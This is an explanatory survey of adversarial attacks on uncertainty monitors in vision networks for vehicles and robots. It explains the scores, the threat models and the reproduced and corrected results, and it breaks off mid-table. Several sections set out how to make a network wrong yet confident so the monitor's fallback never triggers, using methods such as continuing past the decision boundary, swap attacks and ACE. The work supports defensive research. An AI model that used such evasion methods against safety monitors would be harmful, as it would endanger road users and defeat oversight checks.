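# Adversarial attacks that make perception networks wrong and confident at the same time

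## What does an uncertainty monitor measure, and what counts as fooling it?

Robots and self-driving vehicles use neural networks, called perception networks, to turn camera images into labels such as "pedestrian" or "left-hand bend". These networks make mistakes, and engineers want a vehicle to slow down before it acts on one. A common way to do this is an uncertainty monitor, a runtime check that computes an uncertainty score for each network output and triggers a cautious behaviour, the fallback, when the score passes a threshold. Researchers have known since about 2013 that small, deliberate changes to an image can make these networks give wrong answers. Some attacks also keep the uncertainty score low, so the monitor never triggers the fallback. How successful such attacks can be depends first on what the score measures.

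### From camera to brake

Slowing down under uncertainty is an old idea in robot learning. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) gave a mobile robot a cost function that depends on how uncertain its collision predictions are, so it moved cautiously in unfamiliar places and faster where its predictions were more certain.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025) use a classifier's uncertainty to control the speed of a real racing car that drives between coloured cones. The classifier uses images from a forward-facing camera to assign the road ahead to one of seven classes: straight, or a left or right turn that is easy, medium or hard. The software then computes the entropy of the classifier's output, which measures how widely the probability spreads over the classes. When entropy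 is below 2.2, the car runs at the speed the planner requested. The software reduces this to 90% between 2.2 and 2.3, 80% up to 2.4 and 60% up to 2.6, and cuts the throttle from 2.6 upwards. On an ordinary lap, the car slowed in the tighter sections. On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, the entropy kept passing 2.6 and the car repeatedly came close to a standstill.

*Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) studied how much a perfect monitor would help an agent in the CARLA driving simulator. Over a 150-metre drive, the agent followed vehicles that braked at intervals. It received the road as a map from above, and the experimenters sometimes deleted other vehicles from that map. Agents trained with these deletions and no warning learned to drive defensively. Agents that also received a code identifying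 the current deletion generally finished faster and still took the risk into account. The experimenters supplied the code, so it was always right, and all zeros meant that the map was complete. An attacker who could delete the car ahead and leave the code at zeros would give the agent exactly the input it had learned to treat as safe.

Real systems have to rely on an estimate. For each monitored condition, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what a designer should specify: the assumption being monitored, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026) lists degraded modes of autonomy, restricted areas of operation and requests for human help as possible fallbacks. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) orders the options from a safe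 stop, through backing up and replanning, to a human operator. It also recommends that developers report how often the fallback is triggered alongside the collision rate, because a robot that is safe only because it constantly stops is not useful.

*Physical AI* (2026) points out that, even without an attacker, one shared failure in sensing or in the model can invalidate both the permission to act and the assumptions behind the fallback. Uncertainty monitors are especially exposed because they usually take their score from the same network and image that produced the answer, so an attacker who controls the image can influence both. A monitor can also miss errors elsewhere in the system. The racing car plots its path from cones that a separate detector finds, so a mistake in that detector can change the path without changing the road classifier's entropy. The gap is worse for object detectors,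 since an object the detector misses altogether may have no score at all.

### The scores

The cheapest score comes free with any classifier. The last layer of the network produces one raw number z per class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into positive values that sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The softmax confidence is the largest value in a classifier's softmax output, and low confidence counts as high uncertainty. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, stress that such a score only has to rank inputs so that the predictions with the best scores are the most likely to be right. It need not be a true probability. In selective prediction, a user picks a threshold, accepts the predictions that pass and sends the rest elsewhere. Their example is a network with about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of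 small photographs in ten classes. If the network answers only on the 80% of images where its confidence is highest, accuracy on those images rises to about 99.5%. The score is therefore useful on ordinary images, even though it can be attacked.

Entropy uses the whole list of probabilities instead of the largest one:

H(p) = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

Entropy is zero when one class holds all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K for K classes, when all classes are equally likely. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-two logarithms. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) defines the monitor as a rule that returns the prediction if the entropy is at most a threshold τ and rejects the input otherwise.

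With seven classes, entropy can be at most 1.95 nats, or 2.81 bits, so the racing car's thresholds between 2.2 and 2.6 make sense only in bits, although Manchingal and colleagues label some of their values as nats. Suppose the classifier puts 55% on one class and splits the rest evenly over the other six. The entropy is then 2.16 bits, and the car takes the prediction at full speed. An attacker would therefore need only a bare majority on a wrong turn, not near-certainty.

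A single network's probabilities don't show what a differently trained network would have answered. Three methods try to estimate this by collecting several predictions for one image. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times, switching off random units each time, and treats the spread of the answers as uncertainty. A deep ensemble consists of several networks that start training from different random weights. A Bayesian neural network replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution, which starts as a prior belief and is updated in training. It makes predictions by sampling weights from these distributions. Exact Bayesian inference is infeasible for neural networks, so practitioners approximate it. According to Feng and colleagues, the most faithful method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, is practical only for models of up to a few hundred thousand parameters, which is tiny for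 a vision network. Dropout is a crude approximation to the Bayesian calculation.

All three methods end with T lists of class probabilities, p_1 to p_T, and their mean m. The entropy of the mean, H(m), is the predictive entropy, and it serves as the total uncertainty. It splits exactly into two parts:

H(m) = (1/T) Σ_t H(p_t) + MI

The averaged term is the expected entropy, which measures how uncertain the individual predictions are. The remainder, MI, is the mutual information between the label and the model's weights, and it measures how much the predictions disagree with each other. Researchers call the first part aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguous data, and the second part epistemic uncertainty, which more training data could remove. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten digit that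 could be a 1 or a 7. Each model splits its probability between the two digits, so the entropy is high, but the models' predictions agree, so the mutual information stays low.

An example with two models and two classes is enough to show how this behaves. The first class, "pedestrian", is the true one, and the second is "empty road". Values are in nats.

| Model A | Model B | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Averaged answer |
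|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | right |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 | tie |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | tie |
| (0.1, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | wrong |

(In the second row the parts add up to 0.69 before rounding.) With a threshold of 0.5 nats on total entropy, the monitor brakes in the two middle rows. It doesn't brake in the last row, which has the same scores as the first, although both models have missed the pedestrian. The score measures spread within each prediction and disagreement between predictions, not error. High scores and errors usually occur together on ordinary images, because the images that split the models tend to be difficult, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee this.

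A monitor on mutual information would also fail to flag the last row of the table. Smith and Gal note that mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, because the expected entropy cannot be negative. An attacker who makes predictive entropy low therefore makes mutual information low too. Many systems instead use the variance of the probabilities across samples. Smith and Gal show that this variance is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information. In the second row of the table, that term is 0.32 and the exact mutual information is 0.37. Switching scores therefore helps the defender less than it seems to, because both mutual information and variance are high only when the models disagree.

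### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example as an input x′ that is close to a natural input x and that the classifier gets wrong. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a class chosen beforehand. The perturbation budget ε sets how close x′ must be to x. Most commonly, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Researchers usually write ε as a fraction of the brightness scale, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight brightness levels out of 255, which is hard to notice in a photograph.

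The standard way to search within this budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker picks a loss L that is large when the network is wrong, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step α in the direction that raises it, and repeats:

x(t+1) = Proj[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ]

Here y is the true label, and Proj clips any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) used 150 such iterations with a step of 0.002 to attack dropout networks and ensembles. About sixteen steps in one direction use up a budget of 8/255, so the search had ample time to settle. The choice of L determines what the attack achieves, and L can include an uncertainty score as easily as a classification error.

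An adversarial patch is a visible pattern confined to one region of the image, where the attacker may change the pixels as much as they like. An attacker can in principle print the patch and stick it to a wall or a vehicle, whereas a pixel-by-pixel attack requires access to the image between the camera and the network.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. A white-box attacker has the parameters of the attacked model, and a black-box attacker does not. The latter can sometimes query the model, or can build the attack on a substitute model and hope for transfer, meaning that the same image also fools the target. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) keeps this question apart from what the attacker knows about the detector that guards the model. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had set out three levels for that:

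- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks the bare network.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its owner trained it, but has neither its parameters nor its exact training data.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has everything, parameters included, and tries to pass the network and the detector together.

A detector's catch rate can depend heavily on whether the attack was designed to evade it, so the rate means little without a description of the attack. Carlini and Wagner re-implemented a detector that adds an extra class for adversarial images. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the attacks that weren't designed to evade it. When they attacked the network and detector together, the attack succeeded every time, and the average distortion it needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

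Uncertainty monitors blur these levels of attacker knowledge, to the attacker's advantage. A separately trained detector has its own parameters, which can be kept secret. A monitor that computes entropy from the network's output has only a threshold, so an attacker who has the network and guesses the formula has nearly perfect knowledge. Keeping the threshold secret offers little protection, since the attacker can push the score as low as possible without knowing it. With ensembles and Bayesian networks, somewhat more can stay secret, because the attacker may not have all the members or the distribution over the weights.

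An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines the term strictly. The attacker must build the attack after the defender has completely specified the defence, use everything known about it, and obey only the limits of the threat model, which is the agreed statement of what the attacker may know and change. If the defender then modifies the defence, the test has to start again. In practice, people use the term for attempts of very different quality. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which their developers had already tested with adaptive attacks, and circumvented every one. The group concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one must be carefully tuned to its defence. Withstanding an adaptive attack is therefore evidence only that a monitor can resist that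 particular attempt, and the strength of the evidence depends on the attacker's skill.

### Four things an attacker may want

Papers on attacks and uncertainty pursue different goals under similar names, and a result for one often does not carry over to another.

The attacker's simplest goal is to cause a wrong answer while ignoring the uncertainty score, which may rise or fall. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), dropout uncertainty rose under ordinary attacks. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025), the entropy of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, fell on most datasets.

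The joint attack succeeds when the changed image x′ meets three conditions: the predicted class is wrong, the uncertainty score U(x′) is at or below the threshold τ, and the change stays within the budget. This attack defeats a monitor outright. An early version, which Ledda and colleagues ascribe to Grosse and colleagues, required over 95% confidence in the wrong class and an uncertainty no higher than that of the original image. On the racing car, that would be far harder to meet than the threshold. Correctly read images of a straight road have an average entropy of 0.61 bits, and the car first slows down at 2.2. An attack could reach 1.5 bits, which is unusual next to the clean images, without changing the speed. The threshold is what matters for the vehicle, but researchers can use a stricter criterion to learn whether a better-placed threshold would have helped.

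An overconfidence attack lowers the uncertainty score whether or not the classifier's answer is right. This can do harm even if the label stays the same, because networks make mistakes without being attacked. The racing car's classifier misclassified about a quarter of its ordinary test images. When it mistook a hard right turn for a medium one, the entropy averaged 2.45 bits, which limits the car to 60% of the requested speed. An attacker who suppresses the entropy lets the car enter the turn at full speed with the wrong label. Uncertainty has no true value to compare the score with, so Ledda and colleagues judge the attack statistically, counting it as successful if it breaks the correlation between high scores and wrong answers. They class it as an attack on integrity.

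A related attack by Galil and El-Yaniv raises the network's confidence where it is wrong and lowers it where it is right, leaving every predicted label, and therefore accuracy, unchanged. After their strongest attack on one classifier for ImageNet, a large photograph benchmark, about 20% of the model's most confident predictions were wrong. The attacker has to know the true labels, which Ledda and colleagues' version does not require.

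Attacks that only lower the uncertainty score are easier than attacks that must also change the label. To change class, an image must first cross the boundary between two classes, where the network is least certain, and then move far enough past it for the score to fall again, whereas an image that stays in its class can move directly away from the boundary. Ledda and colleagues found that their attacks on uncertainty alone lowered the score more effectively than attacks that also had to cause an error. A curve showing uncertainty falling almost to zero is therefore weak evidence that an attack can make a network both wrong and confident, until one has checked whether the answers changed.

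The remaining goal is to raise the uncertainty score. Ledda and colleagues call this an underconfidence attack and class it as a threat to availability, since the system discards good answers. On a vehicle it causes needless braking, which is a nuisance in a warehouse and can be dangerous in fast traffic. Feng and colleagues showed a form of it on image benchmarks, where their attacks made Bayesian networks reject mostly normal inputs. How hard the attack is probably depends on the threshold. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), which studies networks that classify graph nodes, reports that overconfidence attacks brought confidence close to 1, while underconfidence attacks stayed well short of the worst case, an even split between classes. Graphs are very different from camera images, but the racing car stops fully only at 2.6 bits out of a possible 2.81, which is close to an even split over seven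 classes. An attacker would therefore need to get near the worst case to halt the car, but could slow it down with a much lower score.

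## Do ordinary attacks show up as high uncertainty?

Most attacks on neural networks aim only to change the answer. If they also raised the uncertainty score, a vehicle's uncertainty monitor would also detect attacks, at least from attackers who ignore the monitor. Several groups reported in 2017 and 2018 that these attacks do raise uncertainty. Most of their evidence came from small images and single-step attacks, and the main result on realistic photographs disappeared when another group corrected the code.

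### Why the score might rise

Natural photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Researchers call this part the data manifold, and training constrains a network's behaviour only there. Smith and Gal build on the hypothesis that adversarial examples lie off the manifold. If they do, networks that agree on the training data can extrapolate to these images in different ways, so their predictions should disagree, and that disagreement raises the mutual information.

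The other argument is that many attacks push the image only just across the boundary between two classes, where the network is still uncertain. Some look for the smallest change that works, and others take a single step that moves the image no further. At the boundary the two leading classes are equally likely, so the predictive entropy is at least one bit. That is the maximum for a network with two classes, but one bit is well below the threshold of 2.2 in the racing car example.

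Together, the arguments suggest that an attack should produce high uncertainty whatever its size. A small change keeps the image close to the training data but also close to a decision boundary, where entropy is high. A larger change moves the image well past the boundary but also far from the training data, where the models should disagree.

Smith and Gal showed that entropy and mutual information respond to different things. They took pairs of handwritten digits and made images halfway between them in two ways. Blending the pixels puts one digit on top of the other, which looks unlike anything in the training set. Blending inside an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and rebuilds it, gives a plausible digit that a person could read either way. Entropy was high for both kinds of image, while mutual information peaked only for the pixel blend. They therefore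 favoured mutual information for detecting attacks, because entropy also flags images that are merely ambiguous.

The same paper gives two reasons for doubt. An ordinary attack lowers the probability of the right class or raises that of a chosen wrong one. Smith and Gal point out that this tends to concentrate the probability on one class, which lowers the entropy. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so it must eventually fall too. An ordinary attack with enough steps may therefore achieve much of what the joint attack does, without being designed to lower uncertainty.

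Dropout networks are also sometimes confident far from the training data. When Smith and Gal mapped a dropout network's uncertainty over digit-like images, they found holes where the network confidently assigned nonsense images to a digit class. They attributed these holes to dropout exploring only the neighbourhood of one solution to the training problem. Pooling several dropout networks with different random starts removed some of the holes.

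### Early tests on handwritten digits

The first tests used MNIST, a benchmark of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The usual attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which amounts to PGD with a single step that uses the whole budget.

*Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (Li and Gal, 2017) proposes a training method meant to stop dropout networks from underestimating their uncertainty, and tests it partly on attacked digits. The test compared dropout networks with an ordinary network of the same layout, using FGSM steps from 0 to 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary network was confident in its wrong answers, for example on a 7 that was still easy to read at a step of 0.2. The dropout networks also gave wrong answers, but their entropy kept rising as the step grew.

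Li and Gal then tried to turn all the other digits into a 0 with repeated steps of 0.01. After 40 steps the dropout networks were still fairly uncertain. Where they did become confident, the image also looked like a zero to a person, so the attack had arguably changed the digit. Li and Gal called these results initial and called for much more research. They also noted that attacks that minimise the change to an image can keep it close to the data manifold, where the off-manifold argument is weakest.

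Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, ran FGSM against four kinds of Bayesian network, including Monte Carlo dropout. They computed the gradient through the average of 100 sampled predictions, which is the network's actual output. They tracked entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio, the share of sampled predictions that differ from the most common class. All three rose with the strength of the attack. They also rose when the researchers built the attack on a separate ordinary network and transferred it. Random noise had a similar effect, which the researchers took as a sign that Bayesian networks treat attacked images as moving away from the data.

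These results are weaker evidence for camera systems than they seem, because a change of 0.5 is about sixteen times the common budget of 8/255 for colour photographs and can turn a black background mid-grey. A score that reacts to a change that large may not react to one that a person can barely see.

The noise experiments of Rawat and colleagues also weaken their explanation. The researchers generated images of pure noise whose pixel statistics matched the training set. One type of Bayesian network was highly confident on two kinds of this noise, and the dropout network gave high class probabilities on one of them. The images contained no digits, so distance from the training data didn't reliably produce uncertainty even without an attacker.

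### Evidential networks

Dropout and Bayesian networks need many predictions per image. An evidential network gets its uncertainty from one. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced the softmax with a function that gives each class k a non-negative amount of evidence e_k. With K classes, the network's probabilities and its uncertainty u are:

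S = Σ_k (e_k + 1),  p_k = (e_k + 1) / S,  u = K / S

The values e_k + 1 define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. With ten classes, 40 units of evidence for one class and none for the others give S = 50, a probability of 0.82 for that class and an uncertainty of 0.2. With no evidence, every class has a probability of 0.1 and the uncertainty is 1. During training, a penalty pushes the evidence for wrong classes towards zero. The formula does not depend on which class is true, so 40 units for a wrong class give the same low uncertainty as 40 for the right one.

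Sensoy and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and another on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, then attacked both with FGSM at increasing perturbation sizes. They measured every method's uncertainty by entropy to make the comparison fair. On MNIST, the dropout network kept the highest accuracy but was confident in its errors, whereas the evidential network had very high entropy on its errors. The evidential network differed from the others in the same way on CIFAR-10. The group left out deep ensembles because their version had trained on adversarial examples.

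In the two earlier papers, by Li and Gal and by Rawat and colleagues, dropout's entropy rose under FGSM on MNIST. Sensoy and colleagues used the same attack and dataset but saw it stay low on wrong answers. The networks differed, and small choices, such as which layers use dropout and how the attack averages over samples, probably matter. A dropout monitor's reaction to even the simplest attack therefore seems to depend on details that its user may not think to check.

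Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, describe the high uncertainty of evidential networks as a deliberate design choice. The training penalty promotes uncertainty at class boundaries and far from the training data, the two places where attacked images should lie according to the arguments above. The design can also hinder learning. Pandey and colleagues prove that when the network assigns zero evidence to every class for a training image, the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing from that image. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 classes, an evidential network in the original style reached about 36% accuracy, nearly 40 percentage points below an ordinary softmax network.

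Pandey and colleagues study the vanishing gradient only in training, but it also affects how to read the attack results. An attacker's gradient passes back through the same evidence function to reach the pixels. If an attack removes the evidence for the right class and reaches a point where no class has any, the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. The uncertainty is then at its maximum, but only because the attack got stuck. An attacker could probably avoid this by working on the raw outputs that feed the evidence function. FGSM doesn't test this possibility, because it takes only one step. Feng and colleagues also cite a 2021 attack by Kopetzki and colleagues that broke the ability of Dirichlet-based networks, which include evidential ones, to recognise unfamiliar kinds of image.

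### Cats, dogs and three mistakes

Smith and Gal tested whether the effect held on realistic photographs. They started with a ResNet, a standard image network, trained on ImageNet, and retrained its last part to tell cats from dogs. Only the retrained part used dropout, and they ran it 20 times per image. The earlier layers were fixed, so the 20 predictions could differ only in how the retrained part used the same image features.

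Their detector had to separate attacked photographs from clean ones and from ones with random noise. They scored it by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen unattacked one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. They used a one-step attack, the basic iterative method (a close relative of PGD), and a version of that method with momentum. The table gives their results for the dropout network with a budget of 5/255.

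| Attack | Labels changed | AUC, predictive entropy | AUC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 56% | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Basic iterative | 90% | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Momentum iterative | 92% | 0.05 | 0.66 |

Entropy did worse than chance at detecting the iterative attacks. Its AUC was 0.07, meaning that an attacked photograph had higher entropy than an unattacked one in only about one comparison in fourteen, so a monitor that brakes on high entropy would have braked mostly for unattacked images. Smith and Gal's explanation was that many ordinary photographs were ambiguous to the network. Mutual information was more promising, with a modestly successful AUC of 0.73. Smith and Gal didn't claim that dropout alone was a convincing defence, but they concluded that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own figures, because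 the basic iterative method changed 90% of labels with dropout on and 76% with it off.

Feng and colleagues later examined the code behind these numbers and found three errors.

The first involved batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales its inputs using their mean and spread. The layer takes these statistics from the current batch of images in training and should use stored values in testing, but the code left it in training mode. The code also processed the clean, noisy and attacked images in separate groups. An image's score therefore depended partly on the other images in its group, and the detector could have been responding to differences between the groups instead of anything about the single image. A vehicle's camera doesn't sort its frames into clean, noisy and attacked groups.

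The noisy images were also faulty. The code clipped their pixel values, which ran up to 255, to the range from 0 to 1. This destroyed most of the picture and left the noisy images looking much alike. The network's samples agreed on them, so their mutual information was very small. Because these images counted as examples that the detector should let through, the attacked images looked uncertain by comparison. Feng and colleagues found that this distortion grew once they repaired the batch normalisation.

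The remaining error was applying the softmax twice. Standard attack software takes a network's raw outputs and applies the softmax itself, but a Bayesian network averages its sampled predictions and returns probabilities. A second softmax flattens these, so with two classes a probability of 99% becomes 73%. According to Feng and colleagues, this weakens the attack. It probably mattered least on the cats and dogs, because with two classes the second softmax changes the gradient's size but not its direction, and these attacks use only the gradient's sign at each pixel.

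With the errors fixed, the evidence that uncertainty detects attacks disappeared. Feng and colleagues rejected the most uncertain images first and measured accuracy on the rest, which should rise if uncertainty identifies the attacked images. Accuracy stayed flat or fell, even for a ten-step attack aimed only at the label. The detector did no better than chance, and mutual information had no advantage over entropy. Their measure differs from AUC, so their results can't be compared directly with the AUC figures, but both measures depend on whether attacked images rank as more uncertain than clean ones.

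The errors may affect other papers too. Feng and colleagues found a doubled softmax in all four of the earlier Bayesian papers they re-examined. In Smith and Gal's case it came from Cleverhans, a library of ready-made attacks that Li and Gal also used, as did Sensoy and colleagues. That doesn't show their attacks were faulty, but a doubled softmax is the first thing to check for before relying on their results.

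In Feng and colleagues' tests on digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10, uncertainty still separated FGSM images from clean ones reasonably well, but mostly failed against 40-step attacks that targeted accuracy alone. This fits the boundary argument, since a single step often leaves an image in the uncertain zone and further steps carry it through. The early papers on digits relied mainly on FGSM, which largely explains their optimistic results. An attacker has no reason to stop after one step, so those results cover the easiest case for detection.

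### Printed patches

A printed adversarial pattern has to work across different distances, angles and lighting conditions, so it is much more conspicuous than a pixel-level change and could be easier to flag as unfamiliar. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) built the *APRICOT* dataset to test such questions outside the laboratory. They designed 60 patches against three object detectors (Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet). Each patch was meant to make a detector report one of ten objects, such as a person, a bottle or a suitcase, where there was none. They optimised each patch over many random backgrounds, sizes and rotations to make it robust. Twenty volunteers then photographed the printed patches with their phones in public places, producing 1,011 images.

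The patches were much less effective when printed and photographed. Braunegg and colleagues counted a success when a detector reported an object overlapping the patch with a confidence above 0.30. Faster R-CNN reported some false object 77% of the time when they pasted patches into images digitally, but only 38% of the time in the photographs. The photograph rates for SSD and RetinaNet were 17% and 31%. The patches rarely produced the intended object, which Faster R-CNN reported for 11% of the photographs. Some of the errors came from the patches' shapes. In the digital tests, the detectors often mistook square patches for kites and round ones for doughnuts.

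The detectors' confidence in false objects produced by patches had much the same distribution as their confidence in other detections, so a monitor that used a confidence threshold would do little to separate them. Braunegg and colleagues also tested defences that need no examples of the attack. One estimated Bayesian uncertainty from dropout, and others identified image regions that were unlikely under the training data or that a generative model reconstructed badly. The researchers concluded from these baselines that a defender can effectively flag patches as anomalies in natural images. The patches were designed without regard to these defences, so the result shows how detectable a patch is when nobody has tried to hide it from a monitor.

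All the APRICOT patches invent objects, but other researchers have made patches that hide a person from a detector. Uncertainty is of little use against those patches, since a missed person may have no score at all. Even when a patch invents an object, the benefit depends on how the vehicle responds to uncertainty. Braunegg and colleagues give the example of a patch on the road that a self-driving car takes for another car, so that it stops or swerves. A monitor that responds by slowing down adds little, since the car is already braking for the false object. The monitor would help only if its fallback could discard the detection. The APRICOT results therefore support using uncertainty to catch false alarms, but they leave open whether it can catch a missed pedestrian.

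### An attacker who knows the score

None of these attacks included the uncertainty score in its objective. The digit and photograph attacks were designed to change the label, and the APRICOT patches were designed to target a particular object. In Carlini and Wagner's terms, the attackers had zero knowledge of the detector. Even so, the iterative attacks on cat and dog images produced lower entropy than ordinary photographs did.

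An attacker who knows about the monitor needs few new tools. Smith and Gal suggested that attackers could look for holes in a dropout network's uncertainty, but left this to future work. The attack by Rawat and colleagues already passes gradients through the averaged prediction, and an attacker needs nothing else to add the predictive entropy to the loss.

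## How can an attack make one network wrong and confident?

An attacker can often leave entropy out of the loss when the target is a single network with fixed weights. Pushing an image into a wrong class also lowers the entropy of the network's prediction, as long as the attacker keeps pushing after the label has changed.

### Past the boundary

The table shows the raw outputs of a three-class network as an attack shifts them in equal steps from the first class, which is correct, to the second.

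| Raw outputs | Answer | Largest probability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0) | right | 96% | 0.18 |
| (3, 1, 0) | right | 84% | 0.52 |
| (2, 2, 0) | tie | 47% | 0.89 |
| (1, 3, 0) | wrong | 84% | 0.52 |
| (0, 4, 0) | wrong | 96% | 0.18 |

With a threshold of 0.5 nats, the monitor brakes in the three middle rows. An attack that stops as soon as the label flips ends just past the tie, so the monitor brakes. If the attack continues to the last row, the entropy is exactly the same as for the clean image, so no entropy threshold can separate the two. On this path, the label flips after the outputs have moved by two units, and the monitor stops braking after about three. The extra pixel change needed for the third unit depends on the network.

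Written as a formula, the joint attack picks a wrong class c and searches within the budget for the image x′ that minimises

−log p_c(x′) + λ · U(x′)

where U is the uncertainty score and λ sets its weight. When U is the entropy of a single softmax output, the second term does harm at the start. At (4, 0, 0), raising the second output raises the entropy, so this term pulls the image back towards the right class. At the tie it doesn't favour either of the leading classes. It helps only beyond the boundary, and with a large λ the search may never get there.

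The first term always pushes the output of class c up and the others down. As p_c approaches 1, the entropy approaches zero. The gradient shrinks as this happens, but PGD uses only its sign, so the steps stay the same size.

An untargeted attack, which only lowers the probability of the true class, behaves similarly. It raises each wrong class's output in proportion to that class's current probability, so the leading wrong class pulls further ahead. When the outputs are (0, 4, 0), the attack pushes the second output about 55 times as hard as the third. Smith and Gal pointed out this concentration of probability.

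Ledda and colleagues attacked dropout networks and ensembles on CIFAR-10 by selecting the most likely wrong class and raising its average probability. Uncertainty followed the same path as in the table, rising while the predictions were flipping and falling once the wrong class dominated. The result depended heavily on which image the attack kept. Attack software usually saves an image once the network misclassifies it, and that image may be near the peak of uncertainty. When they always kept the image with the lowest uncertainty, the uncertainty score fell steadily. An attacker who also needs a wrong label should therefore keep the least uncertain of the misclassified images.

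### Asking for both at once

Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, wrote the joint attack as a search for the smallest change δ to the input x:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to confidence(x + δ) > 0.95 and uncertainty(x + δ) ≤ uncertainty(x)

Confidence here means confidence in the wrong class, and ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the summed squared changes. The attack has no fixed budget.

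The attacker needs access to the whole model, including the function that computes its uncertainty. Grosse and colleagues found the uncertainty of Bayesian neural networks too jagged for this search, so they attacked a Gaussian process classifier instead. Such a classifier predicts from a new input's similarity to stored training examples, and its uncertainty varies smoothly. They trained it on only 750 examples for each of five tasks. One was spam detection, and the other four were telling apart pairs of image classes: 1 from 9 and 3 from 8 in MNIST, and trousers from ankle boots and sandals from sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, a benchmark of small clothing images.

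The attack succeeded on every input, although the confidence often stopped at about 0.948, just short of the target. The average change per input value was 0.03 for 3 against 8, and a large 0.194 for trousers against ankle boots.

Grosse and colleagues then dropped the uncertainty condition and required only a confident error. For 3 against 8 the average change was 0.029 instead of 0.030, and for 1 against 9 it was 0.053 with or without the condition. Keeping the uncertainty low therefore required almost no change beyond what a confident error already needed. These are tiny two-class problems, however, and the result doesn't show how much more change the condition would require on camera images.

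Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, built the swap shown in the table into the loss. They took the network's output on the clean image, swapped the probabilities of the two most likely classes, and searched for an image that produces the swapped probabilities. If the match is perfect, the output has the same entropy as the output on the clean image.

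An attack that matches the original entropy also evades a monitor that flags unusually low uncertainty, which ordinary attacks can trigger. Malinin and Gales measured a joint success rate, the share of attacks that both change the prediction and pass a monitor that rejects high uncertainty. They set the monitor's threshold so that this rate equals the share of clean images it rejects. On CIFAR-10, ordinary iterative attacks on a plain network exceeded 90% at small budgets. At 90%, the monitor accepts nine in ten attacked images and rejects nine in ten clean ones, so it mostly ranks clean images as more suspicious than attacked ones. Malinin and Gales note that a defender could reverse the rule or flag scores that are unusual in either direction.

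The swap attack leaves nothing unusual to flag. It made the plain network output the chosen class almost every time. The perturbation budget was 40, presumably in brightness levels out of 255, which is five times the common budget of 8.

### Leaving the label alone

Crossing the decision boundary is the hardest part of a joint attack, and Galil and El-Yaniv avoid it by using errors the network already makes. Their method, Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE), computes how the confidence changes with each pixel, then takes a single step of size ε to raise confidence in wrong answers and lower it in right ones. If the step changes the label, ACE halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times.

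They measured the damage by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). This is the average error rate when one accepts only the most confident answer, then the top two, and so on up to all of them. A good confidence score gives a low AURC. The table shows the white-box results for EfficientNet-B0, a compact network that correctly classifies 77.7% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

| ε (brightness from 0 to 1) | Average step actually used | AURC |
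|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.069 |
| 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.081 |
| 0.0005 | 0.00045 | 0.292 |
| 0.005 | 0.0026 | 0.553 |

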